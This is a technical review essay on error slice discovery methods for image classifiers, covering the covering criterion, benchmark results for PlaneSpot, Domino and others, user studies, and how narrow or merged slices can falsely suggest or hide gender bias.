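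The skin lesion results support them. In 70% of runs, GEORGE split the lesions without a patch into two clusters, one where most had needed a biopsy for diagnosis and one where most had not. The ordinary classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall, 0.922 when the benign lesions were limited to those without a patch, and 0.875 when they were limited to those that had needed a biopsy. Merging the clusters gives a correct general statement about patches, but a doctor would also want to know that the classifier does worse when the benign lesions had needed a biopsy.

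But this objection is stronger against naive recall than against covering. Because Plumb and colleagues pool the slices, a method that returns brown-haired women and brown-haired men separately gets the same recall as one that returns them together. Its recall drops only if it leaves out one of the groups. Konforti and colleagues could keep their small slices and still check whether the slices together cover the whole group.

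Their objection is harder to answer when the benchmark's label is broader than the actual failure. Suppose a researcher meant to make a model fail on everyone with brown hair, but it learned to fail only on the women. A method that returns exactly those women has correctly identified the failure. But its recall against the intended label is 0.70, so it gets no credit at a threshold of 0.8. The criterion is reliable only to the extent that the researcher knows what the model learned, which is why Plumb and colleagues prefer synthetic images, where they can check this.

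### The score needs an answer key

Every formula above contains B, the true blindspot. Researchers who have built a failure into a model know B, at least roughly, so they can use the covering criterion to grade methods on a benchmark. A reviewer with an unfamiliar model is still trying to find B, and therefore can't use the criterion to tell whether a particular slice is too narrow.

Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that complete knowledge of the blindspots is generally unavailable for a model trained on an arbitrary collection of images. Even on COCO, they could measure discovery only for the failures they had built in. They could not compute false discovery rates, because a slice that matches none of the built-in failures may correspond to a natural one. On the synthetic images, they had to avoid sets of blindspots that a different set of descriptions would fit equally well.

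Precision has the same limitation, as Konforti and colleagues note for their own measures. *HiBug2* (2025) states that "error slices have no ground truths."

*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* offers one way around this by proposing a measure of coherence that doesn't need labels for the true slices. This measure may help weed out jumbled slices, but it is unlikely to help with gender. A slice of brown-haired women is coherent, and it may well score better than a mixed-gender slice because the women look more alike.

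Plumb and colleagues suggest instead that a user write down a description of the suspected failure, so that someone can collect new photos that match it and measure the model's accuracy on them. They tried this informally on a claim from earlier work that a model relied on people's hands to recognize a tench, a kind of fish. If so, the model would fail on tench that nobody is holding. After looking at a map of the model's vectors, they suspected that the claim was too broad. They collected 40 photos from Google Images for each of three settings. The model got all 40 right when a person was holding the fish, 39 when it was in a net, and 35 when it was underwater. The model seemed to have trouble only with fish underwater. Five errors in 40 is thin evidence of that, but the results for fish in nets do count against the broader claim.

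This procedure catches descriptions that are too broad or wrong but, as described, would not catch one that is too narrow. If a reviewer writes "women with brown hair" and collects new photos of such women, the model will get 40% of them wrong, compared with 10% of people with other hair colors, and the description will look confirmed. Only a comparison with brown-haired men would show that "women" doesn't belong in the description.

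To make that comparison, the reviewer needs to find the men. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes SemSlicer, a tool that aims to collect every example matching a written description. The paper contrasts this with slice discovery, which looks for areas of poor performance without checking whether they include every example of any human concept. It recommends using discovery to generate hypotheses and SemSlicer to test them. To test a suspected gender bias, the reviewer would run SemSlicer on both "men with brown hair" and the description drawn from the slice.

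### Somebody still has to combine the slices

A benchmark program can easily pool slices because it can look up which ones belong to the same blindspot. A reviewer gets up to ten separate galleries, with no indication that two of them, such as the second and the ninth, show the same failure.

The score doesn't depend on where the two slices appear in the list. If brown-haired women come second and brown-haired men ninth, the method has covered the blindspot, but a reviewer who stops after five slices has seen only the women. A reviewer who reaches the ninth may still not notice that the men have brown hair, because they may also have other things in common, such as suits or beards. "Women with brown hair" and "men in suits" could then look like two unrelated problems.

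Plumb and colleagues say only that a user "could combine" the zebra slices. That is plausible because both slices obviously show the same animal, but they found less obvious cases when they inspected real models. One failure was on neckties in photos without people. Among these, photos of cats wearing ties lay apart from the rest, so a discovery method would probably return them separately. Plumb and colleagues often had to merge several such groups to reach the most general description of a failure, and they suggested that future methods should propose possible merges.

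*HiBug2* describes an experiment that hints at how to test a proposed merge. It used 20 matching images to improve a model on one failing slice, defined by a combination of tags. The model also improved on other slices that shared one of the tags, and got slightly worse on data that shared none. This suggests that the related slices had a common weakness. A developer could similarly retrain a model on brown-haired women and check whether its errors on brown-haired men also fall. If they do, the two slices are probably one problem. However, a single experiment on one slice is weak evidence, and few reviewers will be able to retrain the model they are reviewing.

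## How discovery methods score when coverage counts

Plumb and colleagues tested four existing methods against the covering criterion, using models in which they had planted failures. Most of the evidence comes from simple drawings, but they also checked the main results on photos.

### The SpotCheck experiment

The program SpotCheck draws images with some mix of squares, rectangles, circles and text. The objects can be blue or orange, solid or striped, normal-sized or small, and the background can be white or grey, plain or speckled. The model has to detect whether an image contains a square.

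SpotCheck produced 100 test cases, each with its own images and model and one to three blindspots. Six to eight features varied from image to image, and a blindspot was a combination of five to seven feature values, such as a speckled background, a striped orange square and some text. The researchers planted each blindspot by mislabeling every training image in it. The models, which were small standard image classifiers called ResNet-18, learned these wrong labels. They were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and close to 0% inside them, so they had no sizable failures that the researchers hadn't planned.

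Each discovery method received correctly labeled test images with squares in them and could return up to ten slices. Both thresholds were 0.8.

| Method | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 |

Barlow sorts images with a decision tree, and Spotlight looks for dense regions of images with high error. PlaneSpot, Plumb and colleagues' own method, compresses the tested model's vector for each image to two numbers, which places similar images close together on a flat map. It then adds the model's confidence in the right answer as a third number, clusters the images, and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

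The methods had low false discovery rates, so nearly everything they returned came from a real failure. Their main error was leaving blindspots uncovered. On average, Domino left more than a third uncovered, and Barlow more than half.

These figures probably overstate how well all four methods would work for a reviewer with an unfamiliar model. The researchers first tuned each method on 20 other models with known blindspots, and the reviewer would have no known blindspots to tune on. Tuning made a big difference. On those 20 models, Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.48 to 0.72 when the researchers raised γ, its weight on labels and predictions, from 5 to 10. Spotlight's rose from 0.49 to 0.88 when they doubled the minimum slice size.

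Domino's score also depended on its vectors. When Plumb and colleagues replaced CLIP's vectors with the tested model's own, Domino's discovery rate rose from 0.64 to 0.80 and its false discovery rate fell from 0.07 to 0.02. They explain that CLIP learned from web photos and is poorly suited to drawings of squares. The improvement therefore doesn't prove that a model's own vectors prevent irrelevant splits, such as a split by gender.

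### The same methods on photos

The next test used the everyday photos in COCO. The models had to detect animals, vehicles or furniture, and the planted blindspots were groups like "zebras" or "elephants with people". Real photos are harder to control, and only 65 of the 90 models learned all their intended blindspots, meaning that their detection rate was at least 20 percentage points lower inside each blindspot than outside it.

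Plumb and colleagues lowered both thresholds to 0.5 for this test, but the discovery rates still fell sharply, to 0.09 for Barlow, 0.14 for Spotlight, 0.38 for Domino and 0.48 for PlaneSpot. Even the best method missed about half of the planted failures. Domino overtook Spotlight, which fits the idea that CLIP's vectors work better on photos.

In a smaller experiment on OpenImages, the models had to tell birds from other animals, and each blindspot was one kind of bird, such as chickens. With a precision threshold of 0.5 and a recall threshold of 0.3, the discovery rates were 0.39 for Barlow, 0.56 for Spotlight, 0.57 for Domino and 0.61 for PlaneSpot. The improvement over COCO means little, because the slices had to contain only 30% of a blindspot's images and every blindspot was of the simpler, one-object kind.

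Neither photo experiment provides much evidence about narrow slices, because the recall thresholds are so low that one-sided slices can pass. The drawings provide better evidence about narrowness.

### Several failures at once, and more specific ones

All four methods did worse when a model had more blindspots. On the drawings, discovery rates fell and false discovery rates rose as the number of blindspots went from one to three. Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino only on models with a single planted failure, so their results may overstate how well it works on models with several. Plumb and colleagues cite earlier work in which fixing one blindspot often made a model worse on others, so an engineer who knows of only one may make the others worse by fixing it.

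Every method except Spotlight also covered fewer of the more specific blindspots, which are rarer. A blindspot defined by seven features is rarer than one defined by five because each extra feature roughly halves the number of matching images.

The COCO results agreed on both points. Models trained on COCO were less likely to learn the specific blindspots when the researchers planted several at once, which made the effects of number and specificity hard to separate. Plumb and colleagues therefore built two more sets of models. In the first, all blindspots were of the simpler kind and only their number varied, and discovery generally got worse as the number rose. In the second, each model had one blindspot and only its specificity varied, and all four methods did worse on the specific ones.

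The second finding suggests that real gender bias may be harder to find. "Women with brown hair" is a smaller and more specific group than "people with brown hair". If the pattern carries over to faces, a method is more likely to miss a failure truly limited to brown-haired women than one that affects everybody with brown hair. Missed bias deserves attention as well as false reports of bias.

### How often is narrowness the trouble?

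A narrow slice is only one of several reasons a method can fail to cover a blindspot. For each method, Plumb and colleagues sorted the images in the uncovered blindspots by how the method had handled them.

Some images were in none of the ten slices. Others, which the researchers call "found", were in slices that belonged to the blindspot, but those slices together contained too little of it. A third group was in merged slices, which consisted mostly of failing images but mixed two or more blindspots. The rest were in impure slices, which had too many images from outside any blindspot.

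| Method | Not returned | Found, but too few | Merged | Impure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 2% | 15% | 39% | 44% |
| Spotlight | 13% | 46% | 33% | 4% |
| Domino | 0% | 38% | 36% | 24% |
| PlaneSpot | 0% | 0% | 57% | 42% |

If a model fails on everyone with brown hair and a method returns a slice of brown-haired women, the women count as found and the brown-haired men fall in one of the other three columns. Slices that are too narrow therefore appear in the "found" column.

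For Domino and Spotlight, the "found" column holds many of the images from uncovered blindspots. An uncovered blindspot can have at most 80% of its images in that column, because otherwise it would count as covered. For Domino's average to reach 38%, at least about half of its uncovered blindspots must have been partly found. For Spotlight, the same reasoning gives nearly 60%. In these cases, a user would have seen a clean, convincing slice that left out part of the failure.

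If a method misses a random sample of the blindspot's images, the user sees less of the failure but still describes it correctly. The description is too narrow only if the missing images have something in common, as the brown-haired men do. The analysis doesn't separate these two cases, so descriptions that are truly too narrow could be a good deal less common than partly found blindspots.

Every method failed in large part because it merged blindspots, which is the explanation Plumb and colleagues stress. Merging accounted for a third of the images in the blindspots Spotlight failed to cover, and more than half for PlaneSpot. It probably also helps explain why several blindspots are harder to find than one, since a method can't merge blindspots when there is only one.

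They also checked whether the vectors caused the merging by looking at PlaneSpot's flat maps for the ten test cases in which it had merged the most. In eight of the ten, the blindspots were plainly separate on the map, but the clustering had still grouped them together. That suggests a person looking at the map could sometimes do better than the algorithm.

A merged slice leads to a description that is too broad or muddled. It can also suggest a false gender bias or hide a real one. If a model fails on smiling people and on people with brown hair, a merged slice may seem to be mostly about women, because women make up about two-thirds of each group in CelebA. A reader could then report a gender bias even though no slice was too narrow. If a model fails on brown-haired women and on men with glasses, a merged slice includes both sexes and looks neutral, which hides two real gender differences.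 Nobody has measured how often either error happens, but the second seems more worrying to me because nothing in the slice would prompt anyone to check.

The "not returned" column is more encouraging. Three of the four methods put nearly every failing image in some slice. If the same holds for faces, the brown-haired men that a reviewer needs to see are usually somewhere in the output, though perhaps mixed with unrelated photos. Spotlight was the exception, and Plumb and colleagues recommend that methods divide the whole set of images into slices, including the parts where the model does well.

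There is reason to expect narrower slices on faces than on drawings. A SpotCheck blindspot fixes most of the features that vary, leaving a method only a few along which to split it. None of these is likely to stand out in the vectors as much as gender does for photos of faces.

### Are planted failures like natural ones?

Plumb and colleagues planted each blindspot by mislabeling every training image in a group. Real training data rarely contain a group in which every label is wrong, so the results may not carry over to failures that arise naturally. They raise this objection themselves and call it an open question.

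The researchers reply that no other way of planting blindspots worked as well as full mislabeling, which succeeded every time and which earlier studies had also used. They tried three gentler methods on 50 further test cases. When they flipped each label in the blindspot with 50% probability, the model learned all the intended blindspots in 36 cases. With 30% probability, it did so in 5. When they left the blindspot out of the training data, it did so in none, because the model handled the unfamiliar images well enough.

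This is a good defense of using the method for controlled experiments, but it doesn't address the objection. The COCO and OpenImages results don't either, because the researchers planted those blindspots the same way.

Mislabeling could make discovery easier for at least two reasons. First, errors on nearly every image in a group are a much stronger signal than errors on 40% of them. Second, a model has to learn to recognize a group to give wrong answers for exactly that group, so its own vectors probably separate the group from other images. PlaneSpot and Spotlight both use those vectors.

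PlaneSpot has done badly on another benchmark. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* compares it with three other methods on 886 models published by Eyuboglu and colleagues. For the failures planted in CelebA through misleading correlations, precision among the top ten photos was 47% for the paper's own method, MCSD, 36% for Domino, 32% for Spotlight and 26% for PlaneSpot. PlaneSpot also came last on rare groups and on groups with wrong labels, so mislabeling can't fully explain its success on SpotCheck. Both rankings are weak evidence for choosing a method, because the two benchmarks measure different things and each was won by the method of the team that ran the comparison.

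### CB-SLICE: precise slices of errors

Newer methods keep scoring higher, but mostly on precision. CB-SLICE, which Konforti and colleagues published in 2026, is a good example because its slices are also among the most carefully explained.

It works only on *concept bottleneck models*, which first predict a list of concepts with human-readable names, such as "blond hair" or "heavy makeup", and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. A researcher can overwrite one concept, for instance by switching "blond hair" off, and see how the answer changes.

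CB-SLICE starts with the examples the model got wrong. For each class, it picks the ten concepts whose overwriting would change the model's answers most. It then clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts, favoring clusters whose examples share the same true concepts and the same mistaken ones. To name a cluster, it overwrites each concept again and uses as keywords the ones whose overwriting would move examples out of the cluster.

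The selection step could partly protect against a false gender split. If a model's answers don't depend on its "male" concept, overwriting that concept won't change them, and CB-SLICE should leave it out of the clustering. The protection is incomplete because concepts like lipstick and heavy makeup can stand in for gender. Konforti and colleagues found that the selection step made slices of bird photos more precise, but they didn't test whether it prevents false gender splits.

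The CelebA experiment couldn't have shown a false gender split. The model classified people as male or female, and its two known failures were on blond men and on women with heavy makeup. Both failures involved gender by definition, so a slice limited to one sex was always right. Domino still wrongly included the word "man" in its description of one slice of misclassified women.

On this test, top-ten precision was 0.92 for CB-SLICE and 0.63 for Domino when the researchers trained the two parts of the model one after the other. Precision for the whole slice was 0.66 for CB-SLICE and 0.45 for Domino. Neither measure shows what share of the examples in a failure the method returned.

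A method that clusters only errors can hardly pass the covering criterion as it stands. In the bird experiment, one known failure was land birds photographed over water. The models still classified about 80% of these birds correctly, so slices made only of errors can contain at most about 20% of the group, which is below even the 0.3 threshold from the OpenImages test. A fairer criterion would measure the share of the group's *misclassified* members that the slices contain. A slice of brown-haired women would still fail, because it leaves out the misclassified men too.

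The 80% figure also supports Konforti and colleagues' argument for narrow slices. If the model classifies most land birds over water correctly, "land birds over water" is too broad a description of the failure. CB-SLICE returned a slice of land birds that the model had wrongly predicted to be medium-sized. About 94% of the birds labeled medium-sized in the data are water birds, so the model is likely to misclassify these land birds as water birds. The size error is a more useful explanation than the background alone.

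Other keywords are less convincing, such as "no big nose" for a slice of blond men. Konforti and colleagues attribute the errors to rarity, since blond people without big noses make up only about 1.5% of the men but about 22% of the women. But blond men *with* big noses must be rare too, since blond men are rare altogether. Without the model's error rate for that group, we can't tell whether the nose belongs in the description. The same problem arises with "women" and brown hair.

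### A coherence score that rewards splitting by gender

The MCSD method aims for slices that are both high in error and coherent. To measure coherence, it links each image to its nearest neighbors in the space of vectors and counts the links inside the slice:

compactness = (links between members of the slice) / (number of members)

A slice scores high if its members are mostly each other's neighbors. The researchers compare methods on slices of equal size because a larger slice would otherwise have an advantage.

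*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* reports its compactness score for groups in CelebA defined by blond hair, gender, or both, to show that the score makes sense. Compactness rose every time the researchers went from a broader group to a narrower one, such as from blond people to blond women. They count this in the score's favor, which is reasonable if the goal is to measure coherence. But it also means that a method that looks for high compactness tends to favor groups of one sex over mixed groups, whether or not the model treats the sexes differently.

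Something like this may have happened in the paper's example. The researchers trained a blond-hair detector on CelebA without planting any failure and searched for slices among non-blond people. Domino's slice mostly showed women with brown hair, along with some blond women mislabeled as not blond. MCSD's slice showed women in photos that looked like they were from the 20th century. The model was 75.7% accurate on MCSD's slice, 82.1% on Domino's and 98.2% on non-blond people overall.

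The researchers prefer the more detailed slice. It may well be the better description, and gender may well contribute to the failure, since a blond-hair detector can easily learn to associate blond hair with women. But they don't report the accuracy on men with similar hair or on men in old photos, so, as with the Domino row, the reader can't tell whether gender matters.

The paper includes one score that is partly sensitive to recall, *average precision*. It is usually the precision at each rank where a member of the true group appears, averaged over all members of the group. Members far down the list lower the score. On the CelebA failures, MCSD scored 40% and Domino 30%, both lower than their top-ten precision.

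The table applies the main scores to a slice of 700 brown-haired women when the model also fails on 300 brown-haired men.

| Measure | Score for the women-only slice |
|---|---|
| Precision of the top ten | 1.00, the maximum |
| Precision of the whole slice | 1.00, the maximum |
| Average precision, with the women ranked first | at least 0.70 |
| Compactness | probably higher than for a mixed slice of the same size |
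| Recall, as in the covering criterion | 0.70, a fail at a threshold of 0.8 |

### High precision with the wrong description

*SliceLens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from descriptions instead of clusters. A language model generates descriptions of where a model might fail, such as "bicycle at night" for a bicycle detector. A second model, which handles both images and text, rates how well each part of a photo fits the description. SliceLens keeps a description if errors become more frequent as the fit improves.

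Zhang and colleagues tested their method on more than 12,000 photos in which experts had defined 42 kinds of failure. Its top-ten precision for object detection was 0.73, against 0.31 for the best competitor. GH-ESD, the later version of the same work, reports 0.63 for the best competitor after the team added a newer method to the comparison and gave the older ones a more recent language model, so much of the original lead came from comparing against weaker methods.

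The detailed results show that a slice can have high precision and still have a description that would lead people to collect the wrong photos. One known failure was that detectors missed people sitting in cars. Nine of the top ten examples in the best-matching slice were people in cars, a precision of 0.9, but its description was "out of focus person". Another known failure was that models drew the outlines of partly hidden airplanes too wide. The best-matching slice also had a precision of 0.9, but its description was "airplanes with custom paint jobs".

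The benchmark's design probably contributed to this. Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with correct answers wherever an error didn't fit one of the 42 failures. With those other errors gone, a search for blurry people whom the detector missed will turn up people in cars. Still, the scores were high and the descriptions were wrong, as in the warning about Domino's row. Here the combination appears in measured results, though with cars and paint jobs instead of gender.

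The team's recall of 0.90 comes from a language model that judged matches from descriptions. This method has one advantage over image-based scores, which is that a strict judge could reject "women with brown hair" as a match for "people with brown hair". The judge's instructions require the same objects and conditions, but they also allow descriptions that are merely similar, so the judge might accept this match.

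Ten photos are a tiny part of some of these failures. The largest, red traffic signs mistaken for stop signs, has 1,611 examples, and SliceLens got a perfect score for ten of them. Zhang and colleagues leave measuring completeness to future work. They could start without new labels, since their annotators spent 1,500 hours going through every relevant example. For each known failure, they could pool the slices that belong to it and count how many of its examples those slices contain.

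## Whether people can combine slices into a correct conclusion

The covering score pools slices on the assumption that a reviewer can combine them into the right conclusion. But it only measures whether the slices contain the right photos, not whether a reviewer would reach that conclusion from them.

### The argument for human synthesis

Plumb and colleagues support this assumption with examples from real photos, such as the detector that did badly on neckties without people. A reviewer who saw only the cats in ties would write "ties with cats", which is too narrow. A reviewer who also saw ties on teddy bears might notice that both groups lack a person.

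The researchers combined slices themselves when they studied ordinary models, which had no planted failures. They placed all the training photos of one class on PlaneSpot's flat map, colored each point by the model's confidence, and looked for what the low-confidence regions had in common. They had to merge several separate groups of photos to reach "ties without people" and "cups without dining tables".

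Sometimes they had to split a group instead, as when they narrowed "tench that nobody is holding" to "tench underwater". Earlier researchers had reported that another model failed on photos of baseball gloves without people. The map showed that this model also had low confidence on photos of gloves with people away from a baseball field, and on black-and-white team photos.

These inspections show that experts can combine slices, but the conditions were easy. Plumb and colleagues took most of the failures from earlier papers, so they knew roughly what to look for. They acknowledged this and asked a colleague to pick a new class, "library", where they found that the model had trouble with the outside of libraries and with single bookshelves. They also had a map of the whole class, including the photos the model got right, while a reviewer usually gets a list of separate galleries. They report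 checking only the tench description on new photos.

Even a well-chosen group of images can leave the cause of a model's errors unclear. The images of cups without dining tables included some from sports stadiums, where the cups take up very little of the picture. Plumb and colleagues wondered whether the model needed a table as a clue or couldn't make out such small cups.

### A test with 15 readers

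In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) had other people write the descriptions and then checked them on new photos, as Plumb and colleagues had proposed. Plumb was also on the team.

The researchers trained a model to detect everyday objects in COCO photos, without planting any failures. They then picked five objects at random from those it detected reasonably well: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each object, Domino and PlaneSpot each returned four slices, and the researchers added four sets of randomly chosen errors for comparison, making 60 slices in all.

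Fifteen computer science students each described 12 slices, producing 180 descriptions, three per slice. For each slice, a participant saw the top 20 photos, with the model's errors outlined in red. The participant wrote one description of where the model fails, marked the photos that fit it, and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Participants didn't know which method had produced a slice.

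To check a description, the researchers searched for photos of the same object that matched it and kept up to 40. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a comparison sample of the object. They found at least 15 matching photos, the minimum they required, for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

Of those 136 descriptions, 51% were correct. The figure was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Domino's lead over random errors is much too large to be due to chance, but PlaneSpot's could well be. The 35% is a useful baseline for judging any method, because readers achieved it with errors that nobody had sorted.

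Participants found the Domino and PlaneSpot slices easier to describe than the random errors. On average, their descriptions fit about 13 of the 20 photos for either method and about 9 for the random errors. In this study, slice descriptions that fit at least 15 photos were no more likely to be correct than slice descriptions overall (60% compared with 61%).

The study would probably have detected a strong link, but it could have missed a weak one because it had fewer than 90 descriptions to compare and each verdict was noisy. If a description matches 15 photos and the model gets half of them right, the margin of error on the accuracy gap is about 26 points, which is more than the 20-point cutoff. With 40 photos, it is still about 17 points.

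Readers also disagreed. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, as when they all noticed broccoli on pizza. For 30%, all three descriptions differed. Some of these differences were probably small, because the researchers' instructions treated "children eating broccoli" and "broccoli and small children" as different groups. But small differences in scope matter here, since the dispute over the Domino row is about one extra word. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several candidate descriptions of a slice, which seems wiser than relying on one person's description.

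### Why a tidy slice can mislead

Johnson and colleagues were not surprised that tidy slices often led to wrong descriptions. Discovery methods search for groups with many errors, and this favors picking out the errors within a group even when the model does well on the group as a whole.

Suppose 200 photos show giraffes behind fences. If the model misses 160 of them, a method can fill a gallery with 20 misses. If the model misses only 30, which is close to its usual error rate for giraffes, the method can still fill the gallery. Every photo in both galleries fits "giraffes behind fences", so the two may look equally convincing, but the model has a problem with fences only in the first case. Johnson and colleagues suggest that future methods return a more representative sample of each group.

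### How the search for photos changed the scores

The researchers couldn't label every photo for every description, so they used CLIP to rank the photos by similarity to the description and checked the top 80 by hand. This introduced its own bias, because CLIP seemed to give higher ranks to clear, standard views of an object, which are usually easier for a model. On the 100 photos that CLIP ranked highest for "a photo of broccoli", the model found the broccoli 88% of the time, against 58% for all broccoli photos. For giraffes, the figures were 98% and 83%. Skis showed the opposite pattern, with 62% for the top 100 and 74% for all ski photos.

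In the main analysis, the researchers used CLIP for the comparison sample too, so that the bias would affect both sides of the comparison. They also tried two alternatives. One compared the matching photos with all photos of the object. The other did the same but used a "contrastive" search, which looks for photos that fit the description better than they fit the object's name alone.

| Source of the slice | Main check | Compared with all photos of the object | Contrastive search |
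|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |
| All descriptions | 51% | 37% | 68% |

Domino came first and random errors last under every check, so the ranking is fairly reliable. The percentages are not reliable, because readers of Domino's slices were right either about half the time or nearly nine times in ten, depending on how the researchers looked for photos.

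In a small trial with five descriptions, 75% of the photos found by the contrastive search matched the description, compared with 48% for the ordinary search. But the matching photos it found were also harder for the model, which was right on 30% of them, compared with 47% of the matching photos from the ordinary search.

A reviewer checking for gender bias could be misled if the photos of men and women differ in difficulty. If a search for "a man with brown hair" returns mostly clear portraits and a search for "a woman with brown hair" returns more crowded scenes, the model may do worse on the photos of women only because the scenes are harder. If the photos of men were the more crowded ones, the comparison could hide a real bias against women.

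### Nobody had to combine anything

The study tested whether people can describe one slice, which is only the first half of the process Plumb and colleagues had in mind. Participants saw the slices one at a time, couldn't go back to change an answer, and were told to describe a single concept.

The researchers added that last rule after a pilot study in which participants could write whatever they liked. Many joined two groups with "or", as in "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". So people do notice more than one group, even within one slice, when they are free to list them, but listing two groups is easier than seeing what they have in common.

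A description could also count as correct while being too narrow. If the model does badly on giraffes with any other animal, "giraffes with zebras" passes the 20-point test. So Domino's 73% may include many descriptions with an unnecessary condition. The instruction to fit as many photos as possible wouldn't have prevented this, since a narrow description can fit every photo in a narrow slice.

None of the five objects was a demographic group, although some descriptions mentioned people. The participants were students with some training in machine learning. Johnson and colleagues caution that subject experts, such as doctors or content moderators, might interpret slices differently.

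Later studies have not tested whether people can combine slices into a correct conclusion. In a user study of *HiBug2*, four practitioners used the tool and its predecessor to look for failing slices in a classifier of bear species. All four preferred the newer tool on every criterion, but the researchers did not record whether their conclusions were right. *What could go wrong?* (2024) points out that earlier work had not measured the quality of the written descriptions it produced, and treats finding good descriptions as the main problem. That is progress on describing failures, but it doesn't test whether a person can combine slices. Methods that favor many small, uniform slices, like that of Konforti and colleagues, leave the reader more slices to combine.

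*VISLIX* (2025), an interactive tool that experts tried on a car detector, comes closest to a demonstration. One slice had the keyword "red bus". An expert searched for other errors caused by buses, replaced the slice with the results, and could then change the keyword to "bus". The slice "women with brown hair" may need the same kind of correction. But because the expert searched among errors, the wider slice shows only that buses of other colors also cause errors. It doesn't show whether they do so as often as red buses.

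Another expert used the tool to test a hunch about snow and set a slider so that the slice included five false alarms and eight missed cars. The reported precision of 0.38 and recall of 0.27 mean that the slice had three correct detections. The expert concluded that snow and poor visibility can hurt the detector. That is plausible, but the expert can't learn the error rate from this slice after choosing how many errors to include in it.

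### Showing people what doesn't fit

Johnson and colleagues propose showing users *counter-evidence*, examples that contradict the description they just wrote. Most tools retrieve more photos like the ones the user already has, which can make a wrong idea feel better supported. Several participants asked to see more than the 20 photos, and one wanted to retrieve other images to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

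Researchers had already built something similar for a different task. Slyman, Kahng and Lee (2023), in *VLSlice*, describe a tool for studying which images a model like CLIP associates with a phrase. The user enters a basic caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a second one, such as "a photo of a CEO". The tool gathers the photos that best fit the basic caption and gives each a score:

ΔC = percentile for the second caption − percentile for the basic caption

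A photo that ranks at the 50th percentile for "person" and the 80th for "CEO" scores +0.30, so CLIP rates it as CEO-like. The tool groups photos that look alike and have similar scores, and the user builds slices from these groups. For any slice, the user can ask for similar groups or for "counterfactual" ones, which look similar but have scores of the opposite sign.

In one example, a user collects images of people with glasses, which CLIP seems to associate with CEOs. The similar groups contain more men with glasses, while the counterfactual groups contain women with glasses and have negative scores. The description "glasses" was therefore too broad and should specify gender.

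In a study of 22 people with a background in AI, half used *VLSlice* and half used a plain sorted list of photos. Many of those who used the list labeled a slice "formal wear" when it contained only men in suits. One *VLSlice* user started with a similar slice, but after exploring the counterfactuals he realized he had collected "men in suits" and looked for women's formal clothes as a separate slice.

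These users had left out a gender that belonged in the description, which is the opposite of the mistake a reader could make from the Domino row. Someone who has written "people in formal wear" needs to see women in formal wear whom the model treats differently, while someone who has written "women with brown hair" needs to see brown-haired men whom the model also gets wrong. In a tool like *VLSlice*, those men would be among the similar groups, because the model treats them the same way as the women. They aren't counter-evidence in the sense Johnson and colleagues describe, because they show only that "women" is unnecessary and don't contradict the claim that the model fails on brown-haired women.

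So a tool that retrieves only contradictions could miss the problem. A safer tool would show examples of people who share the attribute but differ in gender, however the model treats them.

*VLSlice* users collected about 85 more photos per task than users of the list, and outside annotators found their slices more coherent. But when annotators looked for photos that users had wrongly left out, the two tools did about equally well overall. On the CEO task, *VLSlice* users missed an average of 54 photos, while list users missed 90. On a second task about nice houses, *VLSlice* users missed 70 and list users missed 41.

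Slyman and colleagues warn that their slices are likely to be precise but may have poor recall, especially when CLIP can't recognize the subject or already represents it in a biased way. For instance, someone looking for bias in how CLIP represents a "healthy meal" starts from the photos that CLIP identifies as meals, which may mostly show Western meals. They advise against using the tool to argue that a bias doesn't exist.

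### Are reviewers quick to see gender?

The warning about the Domino row depends on readers thinking of gender when they see only women. The *VLSlice* study offers some indirect evidence that they do. Although nobody had told users to look for socially relevant concepts, 62% of the concepts that *VLSlice* users named on the CEO task involved gendered features, skin tone or age, compared with 34% for users of the plain list.

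These figures show that people readily use such categories when a tool groups photos for them, but not that they use them wrongly. CLIP may well associate men with "CEO", in which case a gendered description is correct. The question about CEOs may also have made people think of stereotypes, which a question about earrings or hats would not have done. The 62% also combines gender with skin tone and age.

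Users' confidence is a poor guide to the quality of their slices. Users of the plain list produced less coherent slices than *VLSlice* users but rated their confidence nearly as high, at 5.5 out of 7 compared with 5.7.

A simple experiment could directly test both the warning and the argument for human synthesis. Researchers would take a model that fails equally on brown-haired women and men, then show one group of readers a slice of women, a second group a slice of women and a slice of men several places apart, and a third group a slice that mixes both. They would then count how many readers in each group report a gender bias. Repeating the experiment with a model that fails only on women would show how many readers miss a real bias.

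### A check the reviewer can run

Until someone runs that experiment, a reviewer who suspects a gender bias should compare error rates on new photos of brown-haired women and brown-haired men rather than rely on the slices alone.

The reviewer should choose the photos without seeing the model's predictions, because the errors may otherwise influence the choice. Johnson and colleagues took this precaution when they labeled photos. They also wrote down rules for borderline cases, such as whether a giraffe standing near people counts as "people feeding a giraffe". The reviewer will need a similar rule for hair that is nearly black or nearly blond, and should apply it to both sexes.

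The reviewer should also search for both groups in the same way and check the results for differences in pose, lighting or image size that could make one group harder for the model. A third sample, of people with other hair colors, will show whether brown hair matters.

The number of photos depends on how small a bias the reviewer wants to detect. If the model gets about 40% of each group wrong, the margin of error on the difference is

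margin = 1.96 × √(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / n)

where n is the number of photos per group. A margin of 10 points takes about 185 women and 185 men. A margin of 5 points takes about 740 of each, so ruling out a small bias is much more work than detecting a large one.

Software can do some of the collecting. SemSlicer, the tool from *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, uses a language model to label a whole dataset from a short phrase. In the paper's main example, which is also a suspected demographic bias, a developer sees that a classifier has marked a few harmless comments about Muslims as toxic and suspects a wider problem. A search for "muslim" and "islam" would miss comments that mention only, say, Saudi Arabia, but the language model can find those. SemSlicer works on text, so a reviewer would need an equivalent tool for photos.

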